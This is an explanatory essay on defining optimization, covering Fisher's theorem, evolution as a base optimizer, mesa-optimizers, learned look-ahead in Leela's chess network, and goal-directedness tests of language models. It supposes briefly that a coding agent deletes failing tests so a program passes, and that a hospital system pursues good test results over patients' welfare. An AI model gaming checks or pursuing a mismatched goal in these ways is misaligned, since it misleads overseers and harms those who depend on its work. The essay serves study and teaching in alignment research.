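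We can check this with the first generation of the example. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.60 − 2.70)² = 0.325, and dividing by 2.89 gives a partial change of +0.112. This part is positive because the fitter type has become more common. But both types now meet more defectors, so a cooperator's fitness falls from 2.70 to 2.52 and a defector's from 4.60 to 4.36. That lowers the mean by 0.187, so the total change is 0.112 − 0.187 = −0.075.

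Fisher called the second part deterioration of the environment, and he counted other organisms as part of the environment. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes his opinion that evolutionary change in "associated organisms" probably matters more than changes in climate. Crowding also lowers fitness, since a lawn can't hold three times as many dandelions every generation. Fisher put these effects into a formula for the total change,

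dM/dt = W − D − M/C

Here M is mean fitness, W is the genetic variance in fitness, D is deterioration and M/C is the effect of crowding, with C a constant. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, Grafen (2020) thinks that Fisher added this formula mainly to answer the criticism that his theorem predicted an endless rise in fitness.

Biologists still disagree about whether the partial change is the part "due to natural selection". Grafen thinks it is, and points out that Fisher's critics offer no other way to isolate what selection contributes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, because selection often causes the second part too. Birch seems right about the example, since selection makes defectors more common, which lowers everyone's fitness. Even on Grafen's reading, the theorem doesn't guarantee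 that a population will end up fitter than it began.

### Organisms that behave as if they were maximizing

Selection might maximize something other than mean fitness. Birch separates claims about a population's mean fitness from claims about individual organisms. When every animal is a defector, mean fitness is at its lowest, but each animal is doing as well as it can, because switching to cooperation would give it 0 offspring instead of 1. In game theory, this is a *Nash equilibrium*, a state in which nobody can do better by changing alone.

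Many biologists who study behavior rely on the claim that natural selection leads individual organisms to act *as if* they were trying to maximize their fitness. Grafen has spent years looking for a mathematical basis for this. He proves links between equations for gene frequencies and statements about which strategy is best. For example, if every organism already has the best feasible strategy, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on. He doesn't claim that a population climbs steadily toward a peak. In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, he says that biologists' idea of fitness maximization doesn't correspond to a Lyapunov function, a quantity that changes in only one direction as a system moves, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest.

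Birch replies that such a population may still not be stable. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, while two copies cause anemia. If everyone in a place with malaria has exactly one copy, everyone has the best available condition and nobody is fitter than anyone else. But if people pair off at random, about a quarter of their children will have no copy, a quarter will have two and half will have one, so the population leaves the optimum in a single generation. Grafen has discussed cases like this himself. His proofs also assume that fitness doesn't depend on how common a strategy is, which excludes the cooperators and defectors.

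The two sides are closer than this suggests. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, accept that nobody has proved maximization in general, but defend the idea as a way of organizing research. Birch doesn't deny that some traits come close to the best possible. He suggests treating such a trait as evidence that the special conditions for maximization held in its past, then looking for those conditions.

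It is also unclear what organisms would be maximizing, and even biologists who agree that organisms look like maximizers disagree about the quantity. The usual answer is *inclusive fitness*, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives' offspring as well as its own, with each relative weighted by relatedness. An animal that gives up one offspring so that a full sibling can have three more increases its inclusive fitness, because the sibling's offspring are weighted by one half, and half of three is more than one. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed replacing this measure with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help an animal receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, reply that inclusive fitness works and that counting help both given and received can count the same offspring twice.

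### The taste for sugar

Whether natural selection is an optimizer is a separate question from whether the things it produces are optimizers. It might be an optimizer without producing any, just as an engineer who designs a bottle cap can be an optimizer even though the bottle cap isn't.

Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title from the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce. Fifty thousand years ago, calories were scarce, so people who liked sugar and fat ate better and left more descendants. Today calories are plentiful in rich countries and eating too many is harmful, but sweet things still taste good. Yudkowsky writes that someone who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving.

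Our taste buds respond to food much as our ancestors' did, but the response no longer has the same effect. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds were trying to maximize fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting, which doesn't happen.

Animals don't maximize fitness in the way a chess program maximizes its chance of winning, though one could argue that executing adaptations is how they maximize it, just as the program maximizes its chance of winning by executing instructions. The program estimates how good its position is and chooses moves that improve the estimate, so it can calculate what to do even in an unusual position. People with a sweet tooth don't calculate their fitness at all. "They maximize fitness" and "they eat what tastes sweet" predict roughly the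 same behavior in the conditions that shaped the taste, but the second predicts behavior much better in a modern supermarket.

This also limits Grafen's "as if". An organism that acts as if it were maximizing fitness in familiar surroundings can stop doing so when those surroundings change, even if nothing inside the organism has changed.

### Evolution as a base optimizer

A person with a sweet tooth can compare two bakeries and plan a route to the better one, which a taste bud can't do. In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that evolution instilled hunger in him, and he worked out for himself how to satisfy it by opening his fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

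Human evolution is the standard illustration of base optimizers and mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution the base optimizer and human brains mesa-optimizers, because evolution produced brains and brains also search. The *base objective* is what the outer search selects for, here genetic fitness. The *mesa-objective* is what the inner search uses to choose between options, which in people might be food, comfort, friendship or their neighbors' approval.

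Most organisms are not mesa-optimizers in this account. A plant follows rules of thumb that evolution selected, and doesn't search for anything. People sometimes plan, and so can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers. A couple may also plan their lives carefully and successfully but decide not to have children, and so do badly by evolution's standard.

Hubinger and colleagues define *inner alignment* as the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and *outer alignment* as the problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended. Evolution can illustrate only inner alignment, because nobody intended anything when natural selection began.

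### From organisms to neural networks

Evolution is a good puzzle for testing definitions of optimization as long as it is a clear case of selection without a mind, even if we can learn nothing about AI from it. We can use it to ask whether a search needs a stored objective, and whether a system's objective has to be a single score that keeps rising.

People also use evolution as evidence that trained AI systems may pursue something other than what their training rewarded. For that purpose, the comparison has to hold in more detail. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, but they call it evocative and "to some extent" an existence proof.

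The best case for the analogy starts from the fact that evolution and training both keep whatever does well in the situations that arise, and neither builds its own objective into what it produces. Several inner goals may lead to equally good behavior in those situations, as liking sugar and wanting to be well fed once did. If the product can plan, it may pursue the wrong goal competently in new situations, like the red-seeker in the maze. Humans are the only known example of a search producing planners this capable, and we put much of our ingenuity into things other than spreading our genes.

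Critics point to many differences between evolution and training. The commenter who defended calling evolution an optimizer sensibly suggested sorting these differences by whether they undermine the point the analogy is supposed to make. For example, evolution began billions of years before machine learning, but that doesn't matter here.

Natural selection acts on genomes, which build a brain that then learns for decades, while training adjusts the numbers that directly produce a network's behavior. Because of this difference, Quintin Pope and other critics have argued that training is better compared to the learning within one person's lifetime. On this view, evolution only supplied rewards such as food and company, and people mostly come to want the sort of thing that has rewarded them.

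This correction is fair and improves the outlook, but it doesn't remove the problem. If a teacher praises two children for playing the piano, one may come to love music and the other praise. They practice equally hard, so the teacher can't tell them apart until the praise stops.

Training also shapes behavior much more directly than evolution does. An animal's number of offspring is a single, crude measure of everything it did in its life, and natural selection, in Tooby and Cosmides' words, "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation". A training algorithm can score each output and calculate how to change every parameter to improve the score. Trainers can also choose the situations a model is trained on. Someone running human evolution to produce people who cared about their genes could have put sweet shops and contraceptives on the savanna and seen who still had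 the most children.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that detailed feedback helps only if it distinguishes the goal we want from other goals. In the maze, scoring the agent's every step would not distinguish an agent that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. Trainers could add some blue doors, but only if they had thought of the problem. Direct training should therefore make mismatched goals less common mainly where people know what to look for.

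Evolution also differs from training a neural network in that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not make them care about it. A network trained on human writing may well have a concept of what its trainers want. Having the concept isn't enough, since biologists understand fitness very well and generally don't try to maximize it. But biologists learn about fitness after they have acquired most of their desires, while a network might learn what its trainers want before training gives it any lasting goal. Nobody knows how much the order matters.

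Researchers found that a common kind of network layer is already close to a step of gradient descent, and their experiments strongly suggest that some trained networks run something like that algorithm internally. This mostly removes another supposed difference, which was that a genome could easily build a brain that repeats the same process, as a search must, while a network would have to learn each repetition separately in a new layer. The finding makes inner search more plausible, though it doesn't show that the networks have goals in the outside world.

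There is also a mathematical similarity. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) derives Fisher's theorem from a general way of dividing up change that applies to learning and economics as well. In its notation,

change in the mean = b·Δp + p′·Δb

For the cooperators and defectors, p stands for the shares of the two types and b for their fitnesses. A prime marks a new value, and Δ marks a change. With these values, the first term is +0.112 and the second is −0.187. The equation supports treating selection and learning as related processes. But it holds for any such change, whatever the cause, so we can't use it to predict what goal a trained network will end up with.

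Evolution is a counterexample to the idea that a system selected for doing something must want to do it. It is poor evidence of how often trained networks will have the wrong goals, because it is a single case and its search process differed from the one used to train networks. To estimate that frequency, we need to study trained networks.

### When the mower goes

Natural selection produces good design without having an aim, though we tend to assume that good design comes from somebody's aim. We also tend to assume that the thing designed takes on the same aim. The taste for sugar is hard to square with this, because it evolved by helping our ancestors survive and reproduce, yet people eat sugar for pleasure even when it harms their health.

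A mentor can return to the lawn and ask what will happen once the owner sells the mower. The learner will probably say that tall dandelions will gradually take over again, if any are left. No single plant adjusts to the change. The mentor can then ask what sort of lawn would have produced dandelions that do adjust, growing short after something cuts them and tall otherwise. The learner may suggest one where the owner mowed only in some years. That is a good answer, because selection favors flexibility when conditions have varied. A harder question is whether the flexible dandelion is aiming to set seed or just has two rules where the others have one. If the learner thinks it has two rules, the mentor can ask how much more variety it would take before a plant did better by planning.

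Evolution has no goals, so people who eat cake and have no children are not defying it or letting it down. A mismatch between what a search selected for and what its product pursues can still be harmful. If a hospital trained a system to look after patients and the system came to pursue only good test results, the patients would have good reason to object.

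## Language models and learned policies as newer test cases

Researchers can stop a trained network halfway through a calculation, change one number and run it again, which biologists can't do with evolution. Language models, which people now use every day, are also a useful test of the definitions in the earlier sections, which mostly date from 2008 to 2020, before most learners had used a language model.

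### Working out an answer and already knowing it

A chess player can find a move by working through the possible replies or by recognizing the kind of position. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), by a researcher who posts as Beren, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of optimizer. A *direct optimizer* searches for an answer when the question arrives. An *amortized optimizer* has already learned a mapping from questions to answers, and just applies it. The learning is expensive, but its cost is spread over every later use. If U(x, y) is the score of answer y to question x, then

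direct: for each new x, search for the y with the highest U(x, y)

amortized: choose settings θ once, so that f_θ(x) matches good answers across many examples, then answer every new x with f_θ(x)

A direct chess program needs only the rules and enough computing time. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead means considering 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 sequences. An amortized program may need millions of example games, but after training it does the same small amount of computation for any position.

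With unlimited computing power, the direct program would find the best move, while the amortized one would become a perfect model of its examples, including their mistakes. Beren argues that this is why we can't get a solution to AI alignment by asking a text predictor for a textbook from the year 2100. The most likely continuation is what people today would guess such a book contains.

Many systems combine direct and amortized optimization. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses learned guesses to direct its search. It is less clear whether training an amortized system can produce a direct optimizer inside it, which would be a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger's sense. Beren thought that powerful search would be hard to fit into current networks, because information passes through a fixed number of layers and can't loop back. But nobody knows exactly what structure a search requires, so his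 guess needed checking.

### Looking for look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a network suggests moves and a separate program searches through them. The network can also play without the search program, using a single pass through its layers, and its rating when playing this way is above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It learned by imitating the results of earlier searches, so it is an amortized version of a direct optimizer.

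In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead or relies only on rules of thumb. Each of its 15 layers keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so they could study one square at a time. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each player's turn counts as one.

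For their first test, they made a small alteration to each board that changed the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered board into a run on the original. Doing this at layer 10 for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest reduction from any other square, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, averaged only 0.55 across puzzles.

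They also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Removing it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did far more damage than removing the 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal numbers, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

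This is strong evidence of look-ahead, but not of search. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares several lines. They also deliberately chose positions where look-ahead would help.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with alternative lines to test whether the network compares them. Interfering with the squares for one line often made the network choose the other, which is closer to weighing options. Cruz also found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh seemed near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The results varied greatly with the type of position, and the important connection found in 2024 mattered much less in some types than in others.

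*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) found look-ahead again in a newer Leela network, BT4, using a method that doesn't specify in advance what to look for. In one position, the network's choice of a checkmating move also depended on whether the move would stop the opponent's threat of mate.

### Finding the right move and playing another

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have produced the winning move, but the full network played a different one. Look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and the third move could be decoded with a probe with up to 79% accuracy.

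The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned to prefer safe moves. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to make it respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that the original had solved, so preferring safe moves was sometimes useful.

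Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that had supplied the network's training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training objective didn't cause the network's failure.

These results complicate the internal-search definition. Someone who looked inside the network would find it computing a winning line, but couldn't tell from this whether it would play that line. A defender of the definition could require that the search control the output, but then whether the network counts as an optimizer would depend on how often the search does so.

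### A base model continues a recipe

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next *token*, a word or part of one. If its prompt is the start of a leek soup recipe, it will probably continue the recipe.

The base model passes the counterfactual test with "plausible text" as the goal, as any useful network would for its own task.

The June 2026 reply to the newcomer on LessWrong in effect applied the attractor test. It suggested that base models are less like optimizers because a different prompt sends them somewhere else entirely, while AlphaGo always tries to win. The observation is right, but the comparison isn't quite fair. AlphaGo has the same goal from every starting position, whereas a prompt sets both the starting point, like the ball's position in the valley, and the task, like a thermostat's dial. A thermostat still regulates the room after someone turns the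 dial.

A fairer test would keep the task fixed and disturb the text. Suppose we let the model write four steps of the soup recipe and then insert a sentence about a football match. If the text returns to the recipe after this and many other interruptions, the model and its prompt together have a basin of attraction, with a finished recipe as the target. If it drifts into a match report, the model was probably only continuing whatever came last. The June suggestion is therefore a good reason to doubt that a base model has one target across all prompts, but it doesn't show that the model has no target given a particular prompt.

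To show that a language model searches internally, we would need evidence like the evidence from chess. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which language models selected later words before writing the ones in between. That is planning ahead, but to call it search we would want to find several candidate continuations inside the model and something that ranks them, and to show that changing the ranking changes the text.

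The feedback test is also complicated for language models. Every token a model writes becomes part of its next input, which creates a loop, but a thermostat's loop also corrects errors. To test whether the model's loop does too, we could change "two cups of stock" to "two cups of sand" in a recipe it is writing and let it continue. The model has something like a thermostat's feedback, at least for recipes, if it corrects the mistake, but not if it goes on to include the sand.

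### A model plays a shopkeeper

Suppose a two-line prompt tells a language model to play Mr. Finch, who owns an umbrella shop and tries to sell an umbrella to everyone he talks to. Without the model, Mr. Finch sells nothing, but without the prompt, the model wouldn't try to sell umbrellas. The prompt therefore passes the counterfactual test as easily as the enormous network does. Replacing either one with a random substitute would only confirm that sales depend on both.

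The attractor test is more useful here. We can have customers start by talking about cricket, taxes or a sick dog, and see how often the conversation reaches umbrellas. If it nearly always does, the basin of attraction is wide. A customer who says "stop pretending" may push the conversation out of that basin. If we change "umbrella" to "hat" in the prompt, Mr. Finch should pursue the new target just as well. Flint associated this retargetability with agents.

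It is harder to tell whether anything in the system searches for a good sales pitch. The model might compare remarks by how likely they are to sell an umbrella, or it might predict what a keen salesman would say. These invented records of 100 conversations show why the difference matters.

| Opening | Conversations | Sales | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about the weather | 90 | 18 | 20% |
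| Offer of a discount | 10 | 6 | 60% |

Of the 24 conversations that ended in a sale, 18 began with the joke. A model that predicts how successful conversations begin will therefore choose the joke 75% of the time, although opening with the discount is three times as likely to lead to a sale.

A commenter on *On Goal-Models*, a February 2026 post, describes real systems like this, called decision transformers. They predict which actions would appear in a record that ends in success, and take those actions. They often do quite well, but they have no reward function and don't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. To test Mr. Finch, we could put the sales records in his prompt and see which opening he uses. Choosing the discount would be some evidence that he compares openings, though a predictor might also choose it by imitating a salesman who compares them.

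Ngo's post suggests thinking of goals less as utility functions, which score every possible outcome, and more as detailed models of how someone wants the world to be. An architect may have a clear idea of the cathedral she wants without being able to score every other cathedral. Mr. Finch might likewise have a clear idea of a good conversation about umbrellas but no score for one about taxes. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and offers no measurements, but if it is right, a system can have a definite goal without the explicit objective function that Hubinger and colleagues require.

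To test for feedback, we can replace the customer's answers with those from a different conversation. If Mr. Finch's remarks hardly change, he is more like a heater on a timer than a thermostat.

### An agent repairs a program

A language model can also serve as an *agent*. The model writes a command, other software runs it, and the result goes back into the model's input. Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to fix a program that fails two of its forty tests.

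The agent passes the counterfactual test if the program would otherwise stay broken. As with Filan's Go player, its score falls if a colleague was about to fix the program anyway, even though the agent does the same work.

For the attractor test, we could start with different bugs, undo one of the agent's edits or make a file temporarily unavailable. We should also distinguish two possible targets, a working program and a program that passes its tests. If the agent can edit the tests and deletes the two that fail, it was pursuing the second target, just as the maze agent pursued red things instead of doors.

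A coding agent might write down three possible repairs, try each and keep the one that passes the most tests. This is clearly search, because it has options, a score and a choice. But the options are in the transcript and the score comes from the test suite, so there may be no search within any single pass through the network. Beren allows for optimizers that form across several passes. We could test whether the written search determines the agent's choice by changing the test results and seeing whether it chooses a different repair.

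The agent also gets feedback whenever it reads an error message and tries something else. A harder test makes the "save" command silently discard changes, much as the electrician made the heater cool the room. An agent that keeps repeating the same edit does no better than the thermostat, but one that notices the file hasn't changed and finds another way to save the edit has adapted.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

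Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal someone has given it. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. Suppose a random pair averages 15 cm, and a model that measured as carefully as it could would average 18 cm. A model that averages 17 cm would then score (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues estimated the 18 cm figure by testing how accurately each model measured a block when that was its whole task.

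They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all eight. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the shortfall.

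The score usefully separates ability from effort, but it doesn't identify optimizers. A working thermostat would presumably score close to 1, because it does everything it can. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that had learned in training to keep its answers short might take too few measurements because it was pursuing brevity instead.

Persistence can also be misleading. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many measurements a model took before stopping, but some weaker models got stuck repeating the same output, which would make them look determined. The repetition might even count as an attractor under Flint's definition.

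In a 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues examined both the behavior and the internals of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B as it moved toward a goal square in grids of 7 to 15 squares on a side. The model chose optimal moves less often as the grids got larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on one familiar layout.

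When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Using probes, the researchers recovered a rough map from inside the model, including its own position and the goal's, and its moves broadly fitted that map. The map helps distinguish a model heading for the wrong place from one mistaken about where it is. The same problem came up earlier with the woman who pressed a button because she believed it made paintings.

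*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that measures of this kind show how well a formal model fits a system, rather than detecting a goal in it. The objection has some merit, since a researcher has to choose which goals to test. But a good fit can still be informative. The hypothesis that the model was heading for the goal square predicted its moves well on rotated grids, and where that hypothesis failed, the hypothesis that the model was drawn to keys explained many of the errors.

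### Which thing to classify

A thermostat can't warm a room without a heater, so it already raised the question of what to count as part of the system. But a thermostat has one dial, set to one temperature at a time. A language model can use a single set of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, to sell umbrellas in one conversation while repairing a program in another and finishing a recipe in a third.

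The weights alone are a file and, like the card of directions, do nothing until somebody uses them. A conversation can be knocked off course and recover, so Flint's test applies to it naturally. An agent with tools can also try things out and learn that they failed. The file, the conversation and the agent can get different verdicts even when the weights are identical. Leela's network on its own missed the winning move in thousands of puzzles, but Sandmann and colleagues found that the full engine recovered such moves when given enough time to search.

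Which system to examine depends on the decision being made. A company considering whether to publish a model's weights needs to know what optimizers other people could build with them. Someone about to give an agent access to a bank account needs to know whether that agent, with its prompt and tools, is an optimizer. Even if the base model isn't one, adding a prompt and a loop can make the resulting agent one without changing the weights.

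Some goals may still belong to the weights. We can look for them by varying the prompt and the tools and seeing what the system still pursues. The useless key may be an example, since picking it up earned no reward. However, the prompt explained what keys and doors were, and that may have been enough to make the system pursue the key. Researchers could test this by leaving keys out of the instructions and marking the square with a different letter.

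## In what order to teach the cases, and when confusion helps

A coding agent is a hard first case because a learner has to think about its weights, prompt, tools and error messages before deciding whether it optimizes anything. Writers on optimization usually start with something simpler, though they don't agree on what that should be.

### From bottle caps to chess programs

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski asks when a powerful control process becomes an agent, and answers with a list of five kinds of system. Bottle caps come first because they do one job very predictably and have nothing worth calling a sensor. Thermostats sense and correct. He thinks plants are like very complex thermostats, except that nobody can point to the part that holds the target. Guided missiles can keep a simple model of where the target is, although Demski thinks they probably steer by formula and isn't sure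 about real ones. Chess programs search through many moves.

| System | Senses and corrects | Explicit target | Model of the world | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | yes | no | no |
| Plant | yes, in many ways | no | not obviously | no |
| Guided missile | yes | yes | simple | probably not |
| Chess program | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Demski thinks systems start to seem like agents somewhere before the chess program, but he doesn't say where.

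The list is a good starting point, but its cases can differ in several ways at once. The thermostat has a sensor, a switch and a rule connecting them, and the cap has none of these. A learner who calls the thermostat an optimizer but not the cap may not know which of these made the difference. A mentor can also present a wall thermometer, which only senses the temperature, and a heater on a timer, which warms the room without sensing its temperature. Few people would call either one an optimizer. If the learner agrees, their judgment probably depends on the connection between sensing and acting.

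There is a similar gap before the chess program, which searches but is also far more capable than anything else on the list. The forecasting thermostat fills this gap because it searches but does its job no better than an ordinary thermostat. A learner who was impressed by the chess program's search may realize, after comparing the two, that they were mostly impressed by how well it plays.

### Changing one thing at a time

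Flint takes the cases in a different order in *The ground of optimization*. He states his answer briefly, works through the square root of two and the building crew, and then gives the full definition. Next he covers the ball in the valley, then the same valley with a robot in it. He then turns to the billiard balls and the satellite, which he wants the definition to exclude, and leaves the cap and the liver until near the end.

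Dovetail's *Defining optimization* also puts the cap last in its list of difficult cases. Demski puts it first because it serves as the bottom of a scale, which anyone can understand on the first day. Flint and Dovetail use it as an objection to a definition, so it means little to someone who hasn't yet learned the definition.

The valley with and without a robot is the best teaching device in Flint's essay because the robot is the only difference between the two systems. If a wall stops the ball in only one valley, the robot must be the reason. Flint also mentions moving his sleeping dog a few inches, after which the dog still finds his water bowl when he wakes up. This example pairs well with the satellite, which stays in whatever orbit a push leaves it in. Yudkowsky's comparison of Stockfish with a rolling ball, on LessWrong's reference page on optimization, is vivid but less useful for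 finding out why two systems behave differently, since a chess program and a ball differ in nearly everything.

Flint also sorts systems into three nested groups, which a mentor can turn into an exercise. The outermost group is for AI systems that don't optimize, and his example is a network that picks out faces in photographs. The tree belongs in the middle group because it optimizes without being an agent, and a robot that moves a ball to a chosen place belongs in the innermost group. A critical review of the essay points out that the middle group contains no AI, only trees, so the mentor can ask the learner to find an AI example for it. The program for the square root of two is a reasonable answer, and the learner then has to explain why it isn't an agent.

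Neither Demski nor Flint reports testing his order of examples on anyone. Each was arguing for a view, and his order suits that argument.

### What people who teach have written

There is some evidence of how people run courses, but it consists of course materials and the organizers' own accounts, and it includes no record of a mentor and a learner discussing the bottle cap case.

Courses mostly begin with explanation. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an archived guide to an eight-week course, Ngo asks participants to spend about two hours on readings and an exercise before a ninety-minute discussion in groups of four to six. Ngo warns that most people will find some of the reading confusing and says the discussions are there to clear this up. One of the discussion prompts would suit the puzzle cases well. Ngo notes that by some definitions a chess AI has the goal of winning,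 and asks when it is useful to describe it that way, then asks the same about companies and countries.

Google DeepMind's *AGI safety course workbook* is even more direct. Its first exercise opens with a short program that goes through every possible plan, predicts the consequences, scores them and carries out the plan with the highest score. The exercise then gives a toy problem in which people want a robot to push one box into a hole, but the robot's score goes up by one for each box it pushes in. A learner who has just read the program can work out why that might go wrong.

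Richard Ngo, who compiled the course guide, also published *Alignment research exercises*, a collection of a few dozen problems. He rates their difficulty from one to three stars and warns that he hasn't tried them all. None is about a bottle cap or a thermostat, but one asks the learner to predict the result of an evolution experiment before looking at the answer. Researchers split insects into groups and bred from the smaller groups, to see whether the insects would evolve to restrain their breeding. In Yudkowsky's retelling, the insects evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae instead. People who expected restraint had probably imagined how a considerate insect would behave.

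In another of Ngo's exercises, the learner designs a new test of whether a neural network plans internally. The exercise describes an existing test, in which researchers give a network extra time before it has to act and check whether it does better. A mentor could set this exercise before telling the learner about the experiments on Leela's chess network, and then compare the learner's design with those experiments.

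One of the exercises told people to attempt a problem before reading a post, but put the link to the post first. A reader suggested swapping them, since some people would click straight away, and Ngo did. A mentor can make the same mistake in conversation by mentioning Flint's verdict on the tree while asking for the learner's.

Adam Shimi is one of two mentors who have written about what they would change. He ran Refine, a 2022 program at the company Conjecture that aimed to produce researchers with radically new approaches to alignment. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he gives it zero out of five on that aim. The program had mostly consisted of discussing two of his frameworks and giving feedback on ideas. He now thinks it should have started with explicit exercises, a broad tour of the field, and finding as many flaws as possible in people's models of alignment. The score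 doesn't measure how well Refine taught, since he partly blames it on how he recruited the five participants, and he says all of them gained a deep understanding of the problem. He planned no second cohort, so he could not test whether his new order would have worked better.

Altair, who leads Dovetail, describes a fellowship with four people in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Bringing them up to speed took about three months, as it had with an earlier group. He encourages fellows to write explanations of other people's research, because writing shows them clearly where their understanding ends. He also wishes he had asked them to present their projects to one another after a few weeks.

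### One session, invented

The following session is invented. Nadia has read a little about AI but hasn't seen the puzzle cases. Her mentor has a bottle of water, and the only rule is that Nadia writes down each prediction before she hears anyone else's answer.

The mentor asks her to define an optimizer in a sentence. After a few revisions, she writes "something that makes a result much more likely than it would have been otherwise". The mentor asks how she would check. She says she would take it away and see whether the result gets less likely.

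The mentor pushes the bottle across the table and asks whether the cap is an optimizer. Nadia says of course not. The mentor then asks what her definition implies. She reasons that the water would almost certainly spill in her bag without the cap, and almost certainly won't with it. She concludes that her definition makes the cap an optimizer, and says that's stupid.

The mentor mentions that some people would keep the definition and call the cap a feeble optimizer, but Nadia doesn't want to. If she had, the mentor could have brought up the Go player from Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. He is working out how to win, but he scores almost nothing on Nadia's test because a master is ready to take over from him. A definition that lets in a bottle cap is easier to accept than one that also leaves out someone who is plainly trying.

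The next question comes from Vivek Hebbar, a mentor whose problems for would-be researchers appear in *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises*. Hebbar asks people who have found a flaw in a plan for safe AI to name the broadest class of plans that the flaw rules out. Nadia's mentor asks her what the bottle cap rules out. She first says "Definitions that let in caps," which is true but unhelpful. Her second answer is "anything that only compares having it with not having it".

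Her second definition is "something that notices when a result is slipping away and does something about it". The mentor names a thermostat, a ball in a valley, a Go player and a tree, and asks her to judge each one and rate her confidence out of ten. She answers yes for the thermostat, with a nine, and no for the ball and yes for the Go player, both with a ten. For the tree, she writes "yes", crosses it out, and writes "sort of, 5".

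They start with the tree, since Nadia is least sure about it. The mentor says that a tree felled at the base may sprout a new trunk, and asks whether the tree has noticed anything. Nadia says it has responded, but that noticing is more than responding. The mentor asks what more it is, and she is quiet for a while. Then she says, "Noticing sounds as if there's somebody in there." But there is nobody in the thermostat either, and she gave that a nine.

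So she takes the word out. Her third version is "something whose behavior depends on how far off the result is, and changes in a way that brings it closer". The mentor asks her to check the ball again. She begins to write "no" but stops, because the slope's push on the ball depends on where the ball is and sends it toward the bottom. She realizes, to her dismay, that the ball fits her definition.

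Nadia could accept the ball as a case of optimization, as Flint does, but she decides to look for something the thermostat has that the ball lacks. The mentor asks her to compare a working thermostat with the same thermostat after its sensor wire is cut. The heater and the room are unchanged, but the thermostat no longer corrects the temperature. Nadia looks for an equivalent of the wire in the ball and valley and can't find one. To stop the ball responding to its position, she would have to change the ball or the valley. The fourth version of her definition requires "a separate part that picks up how the result is going".

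That excludes the ball. She is still unsure about the tree, but her question has changed from what "notice" means to whether a tree has parts that detect light or damage and pass the signal on. This is a better question because she can look up the answer.

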